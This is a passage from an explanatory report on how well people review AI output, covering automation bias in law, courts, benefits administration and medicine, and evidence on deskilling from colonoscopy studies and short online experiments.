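Requiring people to review AI output doesn't guarantee that they do. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case that Williams discusses, a law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. Other lawyers have told courts that they lacked time to check. Liu and colleagues point out that when lawyers skip the check, opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges have to do it. The firm's records will show the hours it saved but not the hours other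 people spend looking for a nonexistent case.

### Judges who receive risk scores

The trials with law students had no real defendants. The evidence on working judges comes from older, simpler tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. The judge sees the score and makes the decision.

Nielsen and colleagues review research on risk tools in the courts and find little sign of large benefits. A 2019 analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 1.4 million people, found that the tools slightly reduced detention and other restrictive placements. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts removed the studies most open to bias. In preliminary results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, risk scores had little effect on judges' decisions. Courts in Travis County, Texas, however, detained fewer people before trial after the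 county introduced scores.

Virginia gave judges risk scores partly to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison, but the overall imprisonment rate did not fall. When judges departed from the scores, they were consistently more lenient towards young defendants and less lenient towards Black defendants, a pattern that a count of overrides would not have revealed. In another study, about half of the practitioners required to use a risk tool complied only formally and often made decisions that did not match its advice.

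### Lending, fraud alerts and insurance claims

The debt-judgment trial is relevant to some work in banks and insurance companies. A loan officer who compares a stated income with payslips, or a claims handler who looks up when a policy began, does much the same task as a student looking for the balance on an old debt. Links to the right page could plausibly make these checks faster and more accurate.

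In other financial work, no single page settles the question, such as whether a series of transfers is money laundering or how much risk a new customer brings. The consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues is a warning about such judgments, because GPT-4 saved time but led to more wrong answers on a task chosen to be hard for it. But neither that experiment nor the debt-judgment trial tested bank or insurance staff, so we can't take a catch rate from them for loan officers, money-laundering analysts, underwriters or claims handlers.

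Later errors are also harder to count in finance. If a bank turns down a loan on an AI's advice, nobody learns whether the customer would have repaid it. If an analyst closes an alert, any crime behind it may go undetected. A fair test would randomly assign similar cases to staff with and without the AI and record how often staff overrode it. Independent investigators would then reopen a sample of the closed alerts and refused claims. A vendor's figure for alerts cleared per hour measures only output, so it can't show whether oversight has weakened.

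### A simulation of food-assistance reviews

In public benefits, an AI can check the caseworker's work, rather than the caseworker checking the AI's. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. The simulation applies assumed success rates to real records of past payment errors, and no caseworker used an AI in the study.

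From October 2027, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. To lower it, a state can have experienced staff recheck cases before any money goes out, but it cannot afford to recheck every case.

Chohlas-Wood compares ways of choosing what to recheck. A statistical model can rank cases by their risk of error, but the reviewer must then search each risky case for errors. The simulation assumes that checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. A language model can instead read the file and flag a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Checking a flag takes five minutes.

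For the AI, the simulation assumes that:

- it flags 80% of the errors that leave some trace in the file, and none of the others, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned
- 80% of its flags point to real errors
- the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged.

So even if staff check every flag, they correct only 64% of the traceable errors (0.8 × 0.8). A combined method checks flagged cases first, from most to least risky, and then searches unflagged cases.

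In the records used, 27 states or equivalent jurisdictions start at or above 6%. The table shows how many of them each method brings below that level.

| Assumption | AI flags alone | Risk ranking alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main assumptions** | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| **AI flags 60% of traceable errors** | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| **AI flags 100% of traceable errors** | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| **Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors** | 17 | 25 | 24 |
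| **Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors** | 21 | 25 | 27 |
| **AI can detect fewer kinds of error** | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| **AI can detect more kinds of error** | 27 | 25 | 27 |

With AI flags alone, the share of errors corrected is the AI's detection rate multiplied by the reviewer's correction rate, so a weak AI and a weak reviewer reduce it equally. Under the combined method, a weak reviewer does slightly more harm than a weak AI, because a case whose only error the AI misses may still get an ordinary search later, while nobody looks again at a case after the reviewer fails to correct a flagged error. The kinds of error the AI can detect matter most for AI flags alone, and careful human checking can't change them.

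The combined method also takes much less review time in the simulation. Where both methods get a state below 6%, risk ranking alone typically takes about seven times as long. That ratio depends heavily on the assumption that flags are quicker to check and easier to act on. It falls to 2.8 if ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, and to 3.5 if they take five minutes instead of ten. Chohlas-Wood changes one assumption at a time, so the ratio when ordinary checks are both faster and more successful is unknown.

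The paper's limited field data suggest that ordinary checks may be faster than its simulation assumes. In one state, experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes per case to check both earned and unearned income, or about two and a half minutes for each. That is a quarter of the time the simulation assumes and half of the shortest time it tests. From old records, the state projected that such reviews of cases chosen by three simple rules would cut its error rate by about 25%. This projection is not a measured result, and very quick checks may miss more errors.

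The simulation leaves out some of the most serious errors for households. It assumes that a false flag takes five minutes of a reviewer's time but never leads the reviewer to cut a correct benefit, which could happen in a real office where staff trust the AI. The records cover people who received benefits, so they can't show whether the tool would help or harm people a state wrongly turned away. Flags could also delay payments or lead staff to ask for more documents. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing AI flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots that measure how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve the flags. The pilots would replace the simulation's assumed 80% correction rate with a measured one.

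## Why do reviewers miss AI errors?

In the experiments described so far, the share of errors that reviewers caught ranged from about a third, for physicians editing draft replies, to more than half, for law students checking debt claims. An error can get past a reviewer in three ways. The reviewer may never look at the evidence that would expose it, may look but start from the AI's answer and end up agreeing with it, or may notice the error but not correct it.

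Automation bias can contribute to all three. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People then overlook problems the automation missed, or follow its advice when it is wrong.

However, a missed AI error does not prove automation bias, because some cases are hard and the reviewer would have got them wrong without the AI. To tell the difference, researchers need to know how the same reviewers do on the same cases without the AI, and some of the best-known experiments did not measure this.

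### Where the programmers' checks failed

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what their 36 programmers did with each seeded error. Of the 71 errors, 43 escaped.

| What the programmer did | Escaped errors |
|---|---|
| **Ran only the required automatic check** | 6 |
| **Added general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example** | 23 |
| **Tested a plausible but unrelated risk** | 5 |
| **Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it** | 5 |
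| **Recognised the error but did not repair it** | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer never produced a result that could have revealed the error, although most of these programmers did some checking. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge could not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the balance should have been zero. To think of that test, a programmer had to ask what might go wrong with refunds. Some instead asked the agent to check its own code.

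### Not looking

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. Some had chosen not to check because the task mattered little. One of them said, "It is more of a discipline problem." Others realized only afterwards that they hadn't checked, and one said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Eight of the 12 were students, and they were recalling everyday tasks, so the interviews suggest possible explanations but don't show how common each one is in regulated work.

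*Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, found that how intensively people verified the AI's recommendations affected the quality of their decisions.

People may also search less effectively when the AI gives no warning. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Their eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

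*MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as reassurance. This is especially dangerous in triage and supervision by exception, where a low score also means fewer people look at the case.

### Starting from the AI's answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each scan, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

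| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced radiologist typically corrected two or three of the 12 wrong AI suggestions, and a very experienced one corrected five or six. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that put the mammogram's category too high. In practice, this mistake could send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

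Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate the radiologists would have been alone, or whether the suggestions saved time. Correct advice may account for some of the 80% accuracy on the other scans, so the fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates how much wrong advice lowers accuracy compared with no advice.

An earlier pilot, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), had a better baseline because general practitioners assessed skin lesions before seeing advice from a fictitious AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29, even though the doctors had already formed their own opinions. Their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

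AI advice can raise confidence even when it doesn't change the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reread mammograms with AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A second opinion from a reliable AI should raise confidence, but it adds little protection if the resident has not looked at the scan again.

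### Help and harm on the same knee scans

Another experiment measured how often an AI helped clinicians and how often it misled them. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for ruptures of a knee ligament in 200 MRI cases. They read every case twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. Beforehand, the researchers showed them examples of the AI's mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its stated confidence was low.

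With the AI, average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds and accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 assisted readings, clinicians used the AI's correct diagnosis to fix 833 mistakes they had made alone. They gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 132 readings, which made up nearly half of the 290 mistakes that remained.

In the detailed results, the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. Clinicians diagnosed 67% of those correctly when they saw its answer, compared with 77% when they worked alone. Seeing a wrong answer therefore reduced their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, much less than the gaps in the mammography table. Clinicians who had also misread the same scans alone missed about 100 more of the AI's errors, so its answer may have made no difference in those cases.

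The AI misled sports-medicine specialists an average of 1.6 times each and other orthopaedic clinicians 4.5 times. But it also corrected 36 mistakes for each of the other clinicians, compared with about four for each specialist, and cut their reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds. The less expert clinicians had more reason to defer to the AI, and deferring helped them far more often than it hurt them.

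The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. "The mistakes of the AI are obvious," one said. A hospital that asked its staff whether automation bias affected them would probably get similar answers.

### Following the AI can hide the evidence against it

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover an AI's error from their own results. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the labels were meaningless. The physicians saw the outcome after each decision.

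They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others, then rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, but the average ratings were 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at an average of 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

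Because the physicians followed the labels, they saw little evidence of how patients labelled highly sensitive did without the drug. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients with that label, and the other three were too few to judge by. Banks have a similar problem, because they don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid their loans.

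The physicians' opinions of AI and of this system's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the system was untested, and had been trained to follow established classifications. The high ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend, because the physicians had seen patients recover without treatment. The team had already found the same pattern in members of the public, in a study that did not emphasise that the labels came from AI, so part of the effect may come from trusting any official-looking label.

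### Seeing the error and leaving it

There is less evidence about reviewers who notice an error and let it through. The programmers noticed four of the errors they let through but failed to finish fixing them. A surgeon in the cataract study more deliberately left in hair-washing advice that differed from his own, because the advice was not completely wrong.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, measured trust and acceptance separately. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They may have had doubts but couldn't say what was wrong, or they may have found it easier to accept. The averages don't show whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who distrusted it.

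Confidence scores had a similar problem in the knee experiment. Clinicians were especially likely to follow wrong diagnoses in the range that the display showed as 25% confidence, even though the researchers had warned them about low scores. An on-screen warning does not give clinicians the knowledge they need to reach a different diagnosis.

### Working conditions that weaken review

Several ordinary features of a job could make these failures more common, but the evidence for them is uneven.

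A reviewer who has seen hundreds of good drafts has less reason to expect a bad one. One interviewed user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The programming experiment offers some support for this. When a seeded error came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between the failure and the seeded error, they fixed it in 1 of 11. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and success varied from 8% to 75% depending on the programming task. Overall, programmers did no better on seeded errors that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. The experiment therefore leaves the effect of an AI's earlier successes uncertain.

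**Time pressure and quotas.** *MDEF-AI* says, based on earlier research rather than an experiment of its own, that automation bias is strongest under time pressure and when the system has previously been accurate. An interviewed user said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Rushed reviewers can also miss more errors without any bias, because checking takes time. A quota adds a motive to accept the AI's answer, since the reviewer gets credit for closing the case and someone else may suffer the consequences of an error. This is plausible, but neither the mammography experiment nor the knee experiment compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones or varied a quota.

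**Fluent text.** A confident, well-written explanation may make a weak conclusion seem better than it is. Sánchez calls this plausible but notes that the studies in his review did not test it directly. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) also treats it as a possibility. Language models can mislead trained people. In one trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six cases with a model's suggestions. Those who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would need to present the same error in both polished and plain wording.

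**Lack of independent information.** This condition has better support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people also deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The general practitioners who assessed skin lesions still changed correct answers after committing to them, so forming a view first may reduce deference without removing it. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary has an even harder task, because the summary may omit the facts that would contradict it.

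**Reviewers may accept AI errors because they fear being blamed for overriding the system.** Someone who rejects a correct recommendation is visibly at fault, while someone who accepts a wrong one can blame the software. Employers may widen this gap by requiring written reasons only for overrides. The law may not favour acceptance so clearly. Sánchez explains that a doctor could be liable for a misdiagnosis after following bad advice, or for disregarding available information after rejecting good advice. Dratsch suggests in the RSNA release that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Holding reviewers accountable for the final result could therefore encourage checking, while penalising them for disagreeing with the AI could discourage it. None of the experiments described here varied who would take the blame.

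### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) shows how these failures can look like productivity. Its experiment compared three groups drawn from 758 BCG consultants, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

Consultants who used GPT-4 on creative product-development tasks that suited it worked 25.1% faster and produced better work, according to the summary *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Business Data Solutions, 2026). The researchers gave other consultants a business case designed to make the AI fail. Solving it required combining spreadsheet figures with information from interviews.

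Lijo calculated the break-even cost of an error for this task. A firm that recorded only hours would have seen a 31% time saving among consultants who had GPT-4 and the introduction, but not that 40% of their answers were wrong. The error rate was 29.4% among consultants who had GPT-4 but no introduction, and 15.5% among those without AI.

The consultants may have learned from the introduction how to get an answer from GPT-4, but not how to judge whether to believe it. The scores can't show whether they failed to check the answer or checked it and found it convincing.

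Low stakes alone cannot explain the gap between the groups with and without AI. No client was going to act on the answer, so the consultants may have worked less carefully than they would on a real project. But the group without AI faced the same low stakes, and most of its members got the answer right.

Low stakes could still have made the AI more harmful. Without AI, even an unmotivated consultant has to work through some of the evidence to have anything to submit, while GPT-4 supplies a complete answer at once. One of the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues similarly said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort. An experiment could test this explanation by randomly assigning both access to the AI and the size of the reward for a correct answer. If the gap between participants with and without AI shrank as the reward grew, the consultants' results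 would overstate the danger in work for real clients.

### How far the laboratory results apply

Most of these experiments included far more errors than a reviewer should see at work. Dratsch's system was wrong on 30% of the test scans, and the labels in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* were never informative. Cancer was also unusually common in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Half of the cases had it, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 women in Norwegian screening.

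A catch rate from such an experiment is a poor guide to how many errors will escape in practice, because that number also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If reviewers catch 20% of errors and the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, 24 cases in 100 go out wrong. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and the catch rate stays the same, fewer than one in 100 goes out wrong. The catch rate might also differ in practice. It could be lower than in the laboratory if frequent errors made participants there more suspicious, or higher if researchers chose unusually convincing errors.

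Some of the deference was also sensible given what participants knew. After ten correct suggestions in a row, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probabilities, puts the chance that the next one is correct at 11/12, or 92%. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan and usually gets about 80% right has good reason to follow such a system. The evidence in the scan should still count, but Dratsch's experiment partly measures how people respond when a seemingly reliable system suddenly becomes much worse.

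The AI in several of these studies was fictitious, so its mistakes may not resemble those of real software. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product with nine radiologists, who examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Half of the scans came with at least one false alarm from the software. The false alarms made the radiologists more likely to suspect an aneurysm, and inexperienced readers also recommended more intensive follow-up. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

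Mistakes in these experiments also could not injure a patient or lead to a complaint or lawsuit. Real consequences might make people more careful, though some lawyers have filed invented citations despite the risk of a penalty.

Reviewers do not always over-rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them, while in others clinicians trusted the AI too little or dismissed its alerts. The pilot study of nurses contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, who found that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct than on wrong advice.

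People can also recognise many errors under favourable conditions. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored educational videos on their own, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers told them to verify the AI's work but not that it contained planted errors. Given one planted error and one sound score, the experts would rate their agreement higher for the sound score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each planted score differed by at least two points from the AI's original on a five-point scale, and the researchers excluded any error that an expert could not verify from the video.

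## Does long use of AI wear away the skill needed to check it?

Many of the failures described so far are lapses in checking, which more time or a better display might prevent. Deskilling, a decline in a person's unaided ability after regular use of AI, is harder to fix. Suppose a doctor has approved AI-drafted replies for years and no longer remembers that ibuprofen is dangerous with blood thinners. If a draft recommends ibuprofen to a patient who takes a blood thinner, she can read the whole draft and medication list and still approve the reply, because she doesn't recognize the conflict.

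Bainbridge warned of this loss of skill in 1983, but Sánchez's review found direct evidence of it among clinicians in only one study, conducted in Poland.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Detection software analyzes the video and marks suspected growths on the screen.

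Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, as part of a randomised trial. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

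Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

An endoscopist who finds fewer adenomas when working without the software will probably also find fewer of the ones the software misses. But the study did not measure how often endoscopists caught adenomas the software missed, or whether the software saved time.

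### Did the AI cause the fall?

Random assignment decided which days had AI, but all four centres began using it within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The endoscopists may have been more hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, and they did not know the reason for the examination for 37% of patients.

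Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below their rate of 28.4% without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill that the software partly made up for would produce this pattern, but so would a change in patients or workload that lowered detection with or without AI.

The fall was also concentrated in two centres:

| Centre | Detection before AI | Detection after, without AI | Change in percentage points |
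|---|---|---|---|
| **Centre 3** | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| **Centre 1** | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| **Centre 4** | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |
| **Centre 2** | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |

In UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique reads this as a sign that the best performers have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, regression to the mean. A centre that did unusually well for three months, partly by luck, would probably do less well in the next three regardless of what else changed.

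*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a further objection from critics. If the endoscopists had lost skill, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the number of advanced adenomas should both have fallen, but neither fell significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per colonoscopy did fall from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the result only narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas did hold steady, but they tend to be larger and easier to see, so a doctor who was losing skill would miss the small ones first.

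Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The study period included 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist. A change of habit seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the endoscopists could still recognise an adenoma but had stopped searching as hard, and a reminder might be enough to restore the old detection rate.

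The study also shows how a hospital could overestimate the benefit of its software. If it looked only at results from after AI was introduced, it would see detection rates of 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, and credit AI with a gain of about three points. Both rates are lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated the software's benefit in this way, because the doctors working without AI in those trials were using it on other days.

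### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori was also the senior author of the Polish study.

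| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven with 100 to 1,000** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced group did not improve with the software, and did not clearly get worse afterwards. Their result is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps, where a decline might show first. Both groups also took longer to inspect the bowel when the software was on.

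Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill might occur only while people are still using AI and fade once they stop, which would reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. This explanation would reassure a hospital whose software breaks down for a year, but not one whose staff use AI every day and have to catch its errors.

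A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing, because its endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed detection software in half of the examination rooms at one centre and tracked results from 2021 to 2023. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI, by 53 endoscopists. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Doctors who started below 25% showed no significant change there.

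These results are evidence against steady deskilling, but the study had no group that never used AI, so the endoscopists might have improved as much or more over the three years without it. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the findings reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. It also mistakenly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were highly experienced.

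Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from the same data, suggesting that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without AI had found more large adenomas than those using it, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate.

The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports that high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% of findings without AI (79 adenomas) and 3.0% with it (72). These figures are consistent only if the percentages are shares of all the growths found, not of patients. Software that finds many more small growths will lower that share even if doctors miss nothing important. With equal numbers of patients in each group, the numbers of high-grade adenomas are almost the same.

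Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The reply argues that these tumours averaged 20.6 millimetres across, too large for software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture. That is plausible, because a two-centimetre cancer is hard to overlook. But the dispute is about what doctors see with the software on, so it doesn't show whether their unaided skill declined.

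### Fifteen minutes of help with fractions

Randomised experiments can establish cause and effect better than these hospital studies, but so far they have tested simpler skills over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, two using fraction problems and one using reading questions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give the correct answer on request. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone.

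| Experiment | Correct alone, after AI | Correct alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, 354 recruited** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions repeated, 667 recruited** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading, 201 recruited** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Weak participants with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers, so they were more likely to stay in the sample than weak participants without AI. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI was available, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipped questions in that experiment could have been due to chance.

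How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification. But the participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 logic-puzzle experiment, people who asked a simulated AI for help did worse once the help was gone, but they had also chosen whether to ask.

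These experiments were very different from professional work. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the final test came immediately afterwards, and nobody earned more for a correct answer. Adults don't forget fractions that quickly, but the participants with AI had missed some practice and gave up sooner. The same could happen to an underwriter or a caseworker when the system goes down. The experiments can't show whether a radiologist's skill at reading scans or a lawyer's knowledge of case law fades over years of using AI.

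Another recent experiment, by Rani and colleagues (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026), comes closer to the work of checking because participants had to verify claims over several weeks. They did better while they had AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new items straight after using the AI declined from week to week. The experiment had no comparison group without AI, so the decline may have had another cause.

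### Trainees who never learn the skill

Experts can lose a skill by not practising it, but trainees who start with AI may never acquire it, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls never-skilling. The paper adds a third danger, mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct. A junior lawyer who has only edited AI research memos might know how a good memo reads but not how to find a case that is missing from it.

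The evidence is better for beginners than for experts, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin did this with 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that those with AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster. Programmers need to be able to read code and debug to check an AI's work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' performance in mathematics practice but lowered their later unaided scores.

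Other results are more encouraging. The Minnesota law students who used AI early in a project did better in later stages without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists trained with detection software performed better in their later independent work than those trained conventionally. That study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result.

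When trainees do better with AI, the improvement may come from the AI's help rather than from learning. *Impact of an artificial intelligence‐aided endoscopic diagnosis system on improving endoscopy quality* reports a randomised trial with six trainees, in which those using AI missed 25.6% of adenomas and those without it missed 38.6%. This benefits patients, but it was measured with the AI on, so it doesn't show whether the trainees learned from it. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced endoscopists found far more polyps with the software, but after they gave it up, their rate was almost the same as before they started, once the researchers allowed for which doctors did the examinations. These doctors seem to have learned little from using the AI, although several did few colonoscopies in the final phase, so the study could have missed a small lasting gain.

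It is unclear when trainees should start using AI. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy says that clinicians need basic competence in standard procedures before using AI. But it makes no recommendation on whether training with AI should begin on the first day or after trainees have learned the basics, because there is too little evidence.

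### What airlines do about manual flying

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. Autopilots fly most of an airliner's journey, but pilots have to take over when something fails. Replying to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori (2025) cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann that found heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual skills.

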